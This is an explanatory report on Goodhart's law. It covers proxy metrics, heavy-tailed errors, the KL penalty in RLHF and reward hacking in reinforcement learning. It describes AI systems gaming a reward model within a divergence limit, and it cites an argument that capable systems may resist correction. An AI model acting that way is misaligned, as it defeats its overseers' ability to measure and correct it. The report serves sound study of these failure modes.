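Neth argues that Compactness is in one way too weak to explain why proxies do harm. It guarantees a loss only if some lower bound is low enough, and the actual lower bounds may be too high. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet an agent that starts with 2 units of each feature still leaves the principal better off.

He argues that the condition is also too strong, because no goal with a worst possible value can satisfy it. Suppose we map x + y onto a scale between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function that keeps all the states in the same order. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and maximising happiness still leads to (4.25, 0), but Compactness now fails. Every state is worth at least 0, so for u = 0 the set includes everything within the budget, which stretches to infinity because the condition leaves out lower bounds. Starting from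 3 units of each, the goal falls from about 0.998 to 0.986 on the new scale, which leaves the principal slightly worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about unlimited losses, so it has to exclude any goal with a worst value, because losses on such a goal are limited. But a principal deciding whether to use a metric mostly needs to know about ordinary losses, for which Neth proposes two other conditions.

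Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state where the goal is at its maximum, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy takes every omitted feature to its minimum, so it cannot lead to any of these states. The principal therefore gets less than the best achievable result, but is not necessarily worse off than before.

Actual Balance does guarantee that. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that today's state is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum. In the happiness example, no state without beauty is worth more than about 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds if the agent starts with 3 units of each feature, a state worth 6, but not if it starts with 2 units of each, a state worth 4.

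These conditions also require less information about the principal's values. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so neither needs a numerical scale for the goal.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The proof about omitted features already shows that the agent will take them all to their minimum, and the condition adds that the principal would rather keep what it has now. The condition seems useful mainly in practice, because the principal can check it without measuring anything. A ministry that cannot put a number on music can still ask whether it would swap today's schools for any achievable system in which children learned no music. If it would not, rewarding reading scores will eventually do harm, provided the model fits and schools push the scores as far as they can go.

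That last proviso matters a great deal. Neth stresses that his results concern the long run and leave open how soon the harm arrives. A school that makes a modest effort for three years may never get near the point where music disappears. His basic model also has no uncertainty, no other agents with strategies of their own, and no outside events that might stop an agent from driving a feature to its minimum. (He shows that the features can stand for expected values, which brings in some uncertainty, but this version leaves out a principal who also cares about how the features vary together.)

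### When the easy gains run out

Spare budget has the same role in Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart*, which builds on an old story about Soviet nail factories. In the story, planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Wentworth treats the nails' economic value as depending on their number, size and strength.

Whether the number of nails is a good proxy for economic value depends on what the factory changes to increase it. More machines make more nails without changing their size or strength, so the planners can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to install. A smaller mould also makes more nails, but it makes them smaller. The number of nails would be a safe proxy for every decision only if it were a bottleneck, meaning that everything the factory does affects economic value solely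 through that number.

Even with the mould, the proxy may do no harm at first. A mould picked at random would be as likely to be too big as too small. If the factory makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould improves both number and size. Wentworth argues that real organisations rarely start there, because everyone agrees to changes that improve one thing and harm nothing, so those changes soon happen. The remaining changes are those the sales and quality departments argue about. The factory is then roughly at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse.

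From there, the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. Its output may still become more valuable for a while, since perfectionist workers may have been making too few nails. But if the pressure for more continues, the factory passes the best compromise between quantity and quality, and the value of its output falls.

In the discussion under the essay, readers arrive at an example much like Neth's, with a circular limit in place of his curve. One reply explains why anyone would choose x as a proxy. Inside the limit, x can rise without any loss of y, so x and the goal rise together, and x and y conflict only at the edge. If that is right, a ministry that picks reading scores because they have tracked good education in the past may have collected its evidence while schools still had slack, before raising the scores took anything away from the rest of education.

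Wentworth gives only a general argument that most systems start near a Pareto optimum. The claim is plausible for a competitive firm, but a neglected school system may have plenty of improvements that nobody has made yet.

### Goods that are hard to separate

So far the agent has been able to trade any feature for any other, because every feature is assumed to add to the cost. This makes conflict between features unavoidable once the budget is used up. A referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that first accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), wrote that the results depend heavily on these assumptions and that a hasty reader could think the theorems show more than they do.

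In practice, many good things come together. Children who read more history also become better readers, and a well-rested pupil does better at everything. Agents also have to change features through a limited set of actions, most of which affect several features at once. Improving reading without improving anything else the ministry values may be quite difficult, and the more features the proxy already counts, the harder it should be to raise them all while leaving one behind.

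Suppose we add to Neth's example that happiness depends partly on beautiful surroundings, so that beauty can never be less than half of happiness. The proof about omitted features no longer works, because the agent cannot always cut beauty and spend the savings on happiness. An agent that maximises happiness now stops at 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. But a more skilful agent might find ways to make people happy in uglier surroundings.

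| What the agent can manage | Happiness | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty at least half of happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty at least a quarter of happiness | 4.17 | 1.04 | 5.21 |
| Beauty and happiness fully separate | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

With 3 units of each good at the start, the least skilful agent leaves the goal where it was, and the other two harm it. All three use the same proxy, so an error in the proxy that is tolerable with one agent can become harmful with a more capable one. If agents become more capable while principals also get better at specifying what they want, the outcome depends on which happens faster, and the model does not determine that.

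This reply weakens the claim that omitted goods always fall to their minimum. It is less reassuring when an agent has a strong reason to look for ways to produce the counted good without the omitted ones. Schools, for example, easily found that pupils can practise for a reading test without reading any history.

### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that count every feature the principal values but give them the wrong relative weights. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, the system can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many.

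Such a proxy guarantees that the agent will end up at a Pareto optimum, where it could not raise satisfaction without serving fewer meals. But Cross and colleagues prove that for any Pareto optimum, some proxy that rises with both features has its maximum there, as long as the set of feasible states is bounded. That includes the optimum where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest. A proxy that counts every feature can therefore do as much damage as the worst Pareto optimum, but no more.

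In Neth's example, the worst Pareto optima are the two corners, each worth about 4.25. So a proxy that counts both happiness and beauty could do as badly as one that ignores beauty. To see how wrong the weights would have to be for this to happen, suppose the proxy counts each unit of happiness as w units of beauty, when the right value is 1.

| Weight on happiness (w) | Happiness | Beauty | Goal |
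|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the proxy doubles the weight on happiness, the principal loses very little. When both goods start at 3 units, the proxy does harm only if it overweights happiness more than fourfold. A rough estimate of the right weights may therefore be much better than leaving a good out, at least where costs rise as steeply as they do here. Cross and colleagues say that the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the feasible region.

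They also study proxies that agree with the goal about almost every state of the world. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four settings. The principal rates three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent's proxy has the same values for the first three settings but a value of 1 for the collision, so the agent crashes the trains if it maximises the proxy.

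More generally, if the principal regards no state as perfect, a single wrong rating can make the worst state look like the best. With twenty switches there are over a million settings, and the principal would have to rule out an error in every one. The problem is worse when states vary continuously, because a proxy can match the goal as closely as required, over as large a share of the states as required, and still have its maximum at the worst state. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike at that state.

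These results show that such proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. The paper acknowledges this, and says that the proxy with the spike is not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require some account of which proxies training tends to produce, and the paper does not give one. The spike does seem a good reason not to rely on spot checks. A principal who compares proxy and goal on randomly chosen states will almost certainly miss a single bad state, but an agent that maximises the proxy will seek it out.

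Cross and colleagues therefore favour agents that optimise less hard. One proposal is the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top few percent of its options instead of taking the best one. If it chose from the top 1 percent of a million switch settings, and only one of those 10,000 was wrongly rated, it would pick that one about once in 10,000 tries.

### Changing the proxy along the way

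Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The simpler one is to forbid the agent to change the omitted features. If beauty cannot change, every gain in happiness is a gain for the principal. An agent that starts with 3 units of each would stop at 3.58 units of happiness. The goal's value would then be 6.58, very close to the maximum of 6.64.

But the agent would have to hold steady many things that nobody has listed. A NeurIPS referee also objected that this is often undesirable in a world that changes by itself. If the proxy does not count the height of a growing tree, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back to the same height.

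The more ambitious remedy is to keep updating the proxy. The principal checks the current state and rewards the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add most to the goal per unit of budget. The agent works on these for a short time, and then the principal checks again and chooses a new set.

This cannot work with an agent that might wreck an omitted feature for a negligible gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that switching such an agent off immediately gives the best guarantee. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted features only what it can use for counted ones. If it also moves slowly enough for the principal to keep up, every round improves the goal until the most sensitive omitted feature matters as much as the counted ones. They also prove that, with both remedies combined, the process converges on the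 best feasible state if the proxy always counts the most and the least sensitive features and the agent leaves all the others alone.

When the agent in Neth's example has reached 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a little more happiness uses four times as much of the budget as the same amount of beauty, so beauty has four times the sensitivity. The principal should then switch the proxy from happiness to beauty. The agent trades some happiness for beauty, which raises the goal from 6 towards 6.64. At 3.32 units of each, the principal has to intervene again, because an agent that kept pursuing beauty would crowd out happiness just as it had crowded out beauty before.

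Neth objects that the principal needs to know too much. To switch to beauty, it has to measure beauty, which it left out because it could not measure it. To know when to switch, it has to compare sensitivities, which depend on the goal that was too complicated to write down. The referee who raised the case of the growing tree made the same point, and added that a principal that knew all this could give the agent the true goal. Neth also notes that the strongest version of the remedy relies on Compactness and on holding unmeasured features constant.

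He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes help. A principal who cannot measure the goal may still sense whether things are getting better or worse, and could stop when they get worse. That can be hard to judge if the damage is slow to appear or if something else may have caused it. The judgment also depends on what the principal compares the present with. When the agent starts with 3 units of each feature, the goal begins to fall once happiness passes 3.58, but a principal who compared the present only with the start would see no loss until happiness passed 4.

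## Picking the highest scorer: errors with heavy tails

In the budget model, a school raises its reading score by taking hours from music. A metric can also mislead a principal when nobody reacts to it at all. Suppose a ministry wants to find the best school in the country so that others can copy it, and simply picks the one with the highest test score. We can write each school's score as

score = goal + error

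The goal is how well the school educates its pupils, and the error is whatever else moves the score, such as a lucky test day. Picking the top scorer affects only which school the ministry ends up with and changes nothing inside the schools. The pressure on the metric depends on how many schools the ministry searches through.

### Normal errors

Suppose that goal and error are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help us predict the other, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a school scores 4, its goal and error add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, we expect the same amount from each, so the expected goal is 2. For any score, the expected goal is half the score.

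On average, the top scorer has a goal of about 1.1 among ten schools, 2.3 among a thousand, and 3.4 among a million. The winner's goal is on average only half as far above the mean as its score, which is called regressional failure, but a wider search keeps finding better schools. A noisier test slows this improvement without stopping it. If the error has four times the variance of the goal, the expected goal is a fifth of the score.

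### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential curve. For a normal variable, fewer than 1 percent of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. For a power law in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 97 percent of the values above 100 are also above 101.

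Suppose half of all schools are good, with a goal value of +1, and half are bad, with a goal value of −1, so a random school averages 0. The table compares selection under three kinds of independent error with a similar spread: a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error that exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, and an error that follows the power law above and is always at least 1.

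| Schools the ministry keeps | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 52% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Top 1% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Top 1 in 125,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

A bad school always needs 2 more points of error than a good one to reach the same score. With normal error, a bad school's chance of reaching a score shrinks relative to a good school's as the score rises, so almost all schools with very high scores are good. With exponential error, the ratio between the two chances stays the same. With power-law error, the two chances become nearly equal. For example, to score above 50, a good school needs an error above 49 and a bad one needs an error above 51, which is almost as likely.

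The power-law test looks best of the three when the ministry keeps about half the schools. Most of its errors are small, and the huge ones are too rare to matter until the ministry becomes very selective. A trial with mild selection would therefore favour the test that fails worst when selection is strict.

Thomas and Kwa (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the goal and subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent subexponential errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Power laws and log-normal distributions are subexponential. The goal must also have a lighter tail than the error, by more than a linear factor. Under these conditions, as the required score rises, the expected goal value of the options that reach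 it falls back to the average of all options.

The proof depends on how an option can get a very high score. A score of 100 is far more likely to come from a single error near 100 than from a goal of 50 and an error of 50, which takes two rare events. A goal near 100 is even less likely, because the goal has the lighter tail. Nearly all the top scorers therefore have a huge error and an ordinary goal. Thomas and Kwa also proved a converse. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit.

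### What "catastrophic" means here

The word "catastrophic" in the title suggests more damage than the theorem establishes. The ministry ends up with an average school, which is no better or worse than it could expect from choosing at random.

Because goal and error are independent, the schools that score above 10 are at least as good, on average, as a random school. Among schools with an error of exactly 3, only those with a goal above 7 score above 10, so they have a higher average goal than the rest. The same is true at every other level of error. Independence also means that the schools at each level of error have the same average goal as the whole country, so those that score above 10 have at least that average.

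Sometimes the right baseline is the status quo rather than a random pick. If the ministry already has a model school that is well above average and replaces it with the top scorer, it may lose a great deal, so status-quo loss can be positive even when the error is independent.

### Weak, benign and strong forms of the law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, but they look at the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers. In the weak form of the law this correlation goes to zero, and in the strong form it becomes negative.

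The exponential column of the table is a weak case, since further selection neither helps nor hurts, while the power-law column is a strong one. Schools in the top 1 percent score above 5, which requires an error above 4 for a good school and above 6 for a bad one. Under this power law, errors above any threshold average one and a half times that threshold. The good schools in the top 1 percent therefore have an average error of 6 and an average score of 7, while the bad ones have an average error of 9 and an average score of 8. So within this group, a higher score suggests a worse school.

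El-Mhamdi and Hoang base a rough warning on the case where the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all options, the principal should keep at least the top 14 percent. The principal would need a correlation of about 0.99995 to safely keep only the top 1 percent. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one of their examples, the goal also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, and the harm begins only around the top one in four million.

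Their simulations with a log-normal error gave a stranger pattern, in which the goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high. They caution that the computation may be unreliable. The second rise cannot last, because their goal is bounded and a log-normal error is subexponential, so by Thomas and Kwa's theorem the goal eventually returns to its average. But if the pattern is real, a principal who stopped at the first decline would sometimes stop too early.

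In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption of independence and classify cases mainly by where the goal ends up.

| Form of the law | Correlation of score and goal among top scorers | Expected goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| None | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
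| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The case is benign if the goal and the error are independent normal variables and the goal varies more than the error. The ministry learns less and less from differences between top scores, but the schools it picks keep getting better. The two papers define "strong" differently. The power-law column is strong by the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative, but only weak by the 2025 definition because the goal returns to its average instead of falling to its minimum.

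The papers also define the error with opposite signs. The 2024 paper defines it as the score minus the goal, as this report does. The 2025 paper defines it as the goal minus the score, but its results use the 2024 sign. A reader who took the 2025 definition literally would look for the dangerous tail on the wrong side.

### When selection does active harm

Selection can end below the average only if very large errors are more common among bad options than among good ones. As the required score rises, the top scorers increasingly come from whichever level of the goal has the thickest error tail. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error has the same variance and an average of zero at every level of the goal, so a principal who checked only the average and variance would find nothing wrong. But the error's tail gets thicker as the goal gets worse, so the expected goal of the top scorers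 falls without limit as the required score rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example that we can follow in numbers. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never below 0. For an option with goal g, the error exceeds x with probability

e^(−g(x³ − 1)), for x of at least 1

This probability shrinks quickly with x when g is large, but slowly when g is close to zero. Averaged over all options, it is 1/x³, the same power law as before. But the huge errors now belong almost entirely to nearly worthless options. Options with an error above 10, for instance, have an average goal of 0.001.

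| Required score | Options that exceed it | Their average goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 36 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 890 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.001 |

Selection works well at first, because most options that score above 5 have a high goal value. But high goal values become exponentially rarer as they increase, while the frequency of huge errors falls only as a power law. Between the top 1 in 890 and the top 1 in 3,400, the average goal value drops from slightly better than a random pick to almost nothing. A principal who had tested the metric on a few hundred options would have had little reason to expect this drop.

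The damage here comes from the link between large errors and low goal values. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that within this family of examples, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the errors followed 1/x² instead of 1/x³, the average goal would eventually shrink in proportion to 1/x² as well, which is slower.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the goal and error are instead jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal value rises without limit as the score rises, whatever the covariance between goal and error. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively related to the goal, higher scores can go with lower goal values. But score and goal would then be negatively correlated over all options, so the principal could see from ordinary data that the metric was bad.

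### Ten harmful options in a thousand

Dependence can also do damage without heavy tails. Suppose a principal picks from 1,000 options whose scores are normal with standard deviation 1. Ten of them have a hidden harm that raises their score by a fixed number of standard deviations. A random pick is harmful 1 percent of the time.

| Boost to the score of harmful options | Chance that the top scorer is harmful |
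|---|---|
| none | 1% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15% |
| 2 standard deviations | 67% |
| 5 standard deviations | more than 99.999% |

The highest score among 990 ordinary options is typically a little above 3. With a boost of 5, the ten harmful options score 5 on average, and the highest of them scores about 6.5.

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem for an AI system that looks for the most profitable strategy for, say, pricing insurance. Some strategies are unethical, in the sense that customers or regulators may later punish the company for them. The system's estimate of profit leaves out this expected penalty. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable once the penalty is included, leaving it out gives the unethical ones higher scores.

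Beale and colleagues measure the effect with an odds ratio. If a fraction η of all strategies is unethical, and the system picks an unethical one with probability p, then

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

A ratio of 1 means optimising is no riskier than a random pick. In the example with 1,000 options, a boost of 2 standard deviations gives a ratio of about 200. When returns are normally distributed and those of unethical strategies are even slightly higher on average or more variable, the ratio grows without limit as the number of strategies rises. The system then becomes almost certain to pick an unethical strategy, however few there are.

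The ratio levels off when returns follow a power law. Suppose the apparent returns of unethical strategies are more variable by a factor of 1 + γ, and the probability of a return above x falls as 1/x^ν. The ratio then approaches (1 + γ)^ν. For ν = 7, this is about 1.4 if unethical returns are 5 percent more variable, and about 17 if they are 50 percent more variable. A higher average return alone has no effect on the limit.

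Thin tails are therefore the dangerous case here, although they were the safe case when the error was independent. They make extreme scores very rare, so even a small systematic advantage decides which option scores highest. With heavy tails, extreme scores are common enough that a lucky ordinary option can outscore a harmful or a good one, so any other influence on the score matters less.

Beale and colleagues describe their model as deliberately oversimplified. Its main results assume that the strategies' returns are independent, and concern how often the system picks an unethical strategy, not how much damage that does. If the penalty is small, the owners may still gain overall.

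To find such strategies in advance, Beale and colleagues recommend ranking a sample of strategies by score and having people inspect the top few. In the model, with the 1,000 options and a boost of 5, inspecting ten at random would turn up a harmful one about a tenth of the time, while the top ten would be nearly all harmful. This works because people inspect the high-scoring strategies an optimiser would pick, but they still need to be able to recognise the harm.

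### Penalising departures from a base model

AI developers face a version of this problem when they train language models with human feedback. They collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. They then train the language model to get high scores. Because the reward model makes errors, developers usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its base model, the version it started from. They hope the reward model's scores remain reliable for answers like those the base model would give.

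The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), then

KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is how much more likely training has made each answer, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty is unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. If the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, then for any average reward and any KL divergence above zero, some trained model exceeds that reward with less than that divergence.

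Their construction makes extreme answers slightly more likely. Suppose that the base model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and that training raises this probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. As t rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from about 0.15 to about 0.0003, while the gain does not shrink. The divergence falls because the probability 10/t shrinks faster than the logarithm in the formula grows. If the original probability were e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would stay near 10 however large t became.

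At t = 1,000,000 the model gives its ordinary answers 99.999 percent of the time. If its true usefulness has a light tail, the change barely increases that usefulness but greatly raises the reward model's score. This theorem does not require error and goal to be independent. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the tails are light and error and goal are independent, the true usefulness of the best model grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided that usefulness has no upper bound.

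The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together. They worry more about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as some developers do. In their toy model, an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it games the reward and how extreme the gaming is. Once the gaming is extreme enough, the system gets the most reward by giving up quality to make room for more gaming within the same limit on divergence.

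### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a version of the chat model Llama. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

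Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also ran a search that changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only moderately well, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. If a model used this sequence 1 percent of the time and otherwise wrote as Llama does, its KL divergence from Llama would be about 13.35, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. A model that gave only the top-scoring one in roughly 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers would have the same divergence and a much larger gain in reward.

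This is decent evidence that these two reward models have light tails over the range the researchers could reach. It does not cover larger or newer reward models. The search covered only a tiny share of all possible token sequences, so it could have missed a few extreme ones. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, not the tail of the error. The error could in principle be heavy-tailed even when the reward is light-tailed, if a heavy-tailed goal cancels it out, although the researchers think this is unlikely.

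### Dependence may matter more than tails

If tails are light, as the measurements suggest, and errors are independent of quality, more optimisation should keep improving a language model. Yet experiments have found that its true quality eventually declines. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and quality are dependent, so the features that fool the reward model may also make the answers worse.

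Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how easily the good result for light tails can fail. The goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For mediocre options, those with a goal between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. All other options have no error. This metric is unbiased and has light tails everywhere. But an excellent option needs a goal of 10 to score 10, which is almost impossible, while a mediocre one needs only an error of about five standard deviations. The top scorers are therefore mediocre, and their expected goal never exceeds 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0 rather than 1, but their point stands. The metric would be better for selection if it were less accurate for the best options. With the larger error for every option, the expected goal would be a fifth of the score and would grow without limit.

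Thomas and Kwa had already shown that an unbiased metric can lead to choices worse than a random pick. In their example, the metric is as likely to overrate an option as to underrate it by the same amount, but these errors grow rapidly as options get worse. Underrated options score too low to be picked, so the highest scorer is a terrible option that the metric overrated.

Assuming that the error is independent of the goal can be reasonable. A confident tone may raise a reader's rating of an answer without making the answer better or worse, and errors from many such small causes could be roughly unrelated to quality. These causes are neutral parents of the rating. But when a proxy has an unwanted parent, such as rat breeding in Hanoi, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, and selecting for high scores then does active harm.

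This makes the tails secondary in cases like Hanoi's. When harmful options have an advantage in the metric, the tails still affect how much selection it takes before the harmful options dominate. But a principal that knows only that its metric has light tails does not know whether harder optimisation is safe.

### Can the breaking point be found in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know beforehand how far it is safe to optimise a general-purpose AI system. Developers cannot express everything they want from such a system as a mathematical function, so they cannot know the shape of the error's tail, where the error is the difference between the metric and what they want. Maier and colleagues add that the error can grow in any of the many respects that the metric leaves open, which makes a thin tail unlikely. They conclude that harm from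 further optimisation is a plausible default and that developers should set a limit in advance, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

The argument assumes that training keeps only the top fraction of possible models by score, which real training may not do. It also relies on the tail results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which Maier and colleagues acknowledge are proved only for specific distributions. Those results do not imply that harm is the default. For example, if the error is independent, the worst outcome is a return to the average.

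The weakest step in the argument is the one from a goal that nobody can write down to an error that nobody can know. A ministry without a formula for good education can still learn something about the errors by sending experienced inspectors to fifty schools and comparing their judgements with the test scores. But the argument is stronger for extreme errors, because fifty schools, or even five hundred, reveal little about errors that occur once in several thousand. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, those rare errors made a useful metric harmful. Inspecting the top scorers would help, if the principal can recognise a bad option.

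A principal who doesn't know the breaking point could also check the goal along the way and stop when things get worse. Maier and colleagues reject this for advanced AI because they expect capable systems to resist correction, so developers might notice the problem only when they could no longer stop it. That expectation is a separate premise that doesn't follow from the mathematics of tails, and it doesn't apply to a ministry searching for a good school, which can change its mind.

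*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more hopeful result about limits on capability, called "Goldilocks' law". In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. But however little information the principal can supply, some proxy leaves the principal better off than it is now if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. The theorem shows that a safe level of capability exists for such a proxy, but it does not identify that level.

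## Agents in simulated worlds: how capability turns a tolerable proxy into a harmful one

In a simulation, researchers can look for a safe level of capability directly, because they write the goal themselves, train an agent on a proxy and measure both. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, in which later rewards usually count for less. The agent trains on one reward, the proxy, and the researchers use another, the goal, only to judge the result.

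### Almost any proxy can be gamed in principle

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if the agent has two available policies, A and B, such that switching from A to B raises the proxy and lowers the goal:

proxy(A) < proxy(B) and goal(A) > goal(B)

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is safe, because the kitchen is worth no more than either counted room and leaving it out never reverses the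 order of two choices.

Rounding can be safe or unsafe in the same way. Suppose three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. Rounding is safe here because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

These pairs are safe only if the robot can't choose at random. Under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both proxy and goal. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and also cleans the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the goal. The pair is then hackable, because switching from the second behavior to the first raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score.

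Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, an agent that can choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that may pick actions at random, can raise the proxy while lowering the goal. The only exceptions are when the proxy and the goal rank all policies identically, or when one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside those two exceptions, some small shift in these frequencies raises the proxy's sum and lowers the goal's. This remains true among policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, and among those that are nearly deterministic, because the agent can still make small shifts in any direction.

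Non-trivial safe pairs do exist when the agent has a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones. One can be found by gradually changing the goal into a reward that reverses the order of two policies. The two policies must tie just before their order reverses. A reward at the first such tie has lost a distinction that the goal makes but has not reversed any. Skalse and colleagues show that this gradual change can always avoid rewards that make all policies tie. Some infinite sets of policies also allow safe pairs.

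The theorem does not imply that harm is likely or large. A pair of policies counts as hackable however small the drop in the goal, and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. The definition is also symmetric. A robot that learns to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on dishes and very well on what people want, but nobody needs to worry that training it to wash dishes will produce that policy. The definition has no baseline either, so both policies may be far better than what the principal had before. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

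### Why the goal rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how training can first help the goal and then harm it. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies determine the policy's expected total reward under any reward function, so we can treat the policy as a point with the frequencies as its coordinates.

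The points that represent possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. Each corner represents a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy's point through the polytope, roughly along the route that raises the proxy fastest.

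An agent that begins by acting at random has its point inside the polytope. The point can move straight in the proxy's direction. As with the rat bounty, this also helps the goal if the angle between proxy and goal is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the point reaches a face and can't go further that way, because no policy produces the frequencies beyond it. It then follows the face in the direction that still raises the proxy most. The goal may keep rising along the face or start to fall.

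A two-dimensional example shows how. The proxy points straight up, and the goal points 60 degrees to the right of it. Each unit of upward movement adds 1 to the proxy and cos 60° = 0.5 to the goal. After 4 units, the path meets a wall that leans to the left. Each further unit of movement follows the wall, going 0.87 to the left and 0.5 up, which adds 0.5 to the proxy and takes 0.5 from the goal.

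| Position | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| At the wall | 4 | 2 |
| 3 units along the wall | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 units along the wall | 6 | 0 |
| 6 units along the wall | 7 | −1 |

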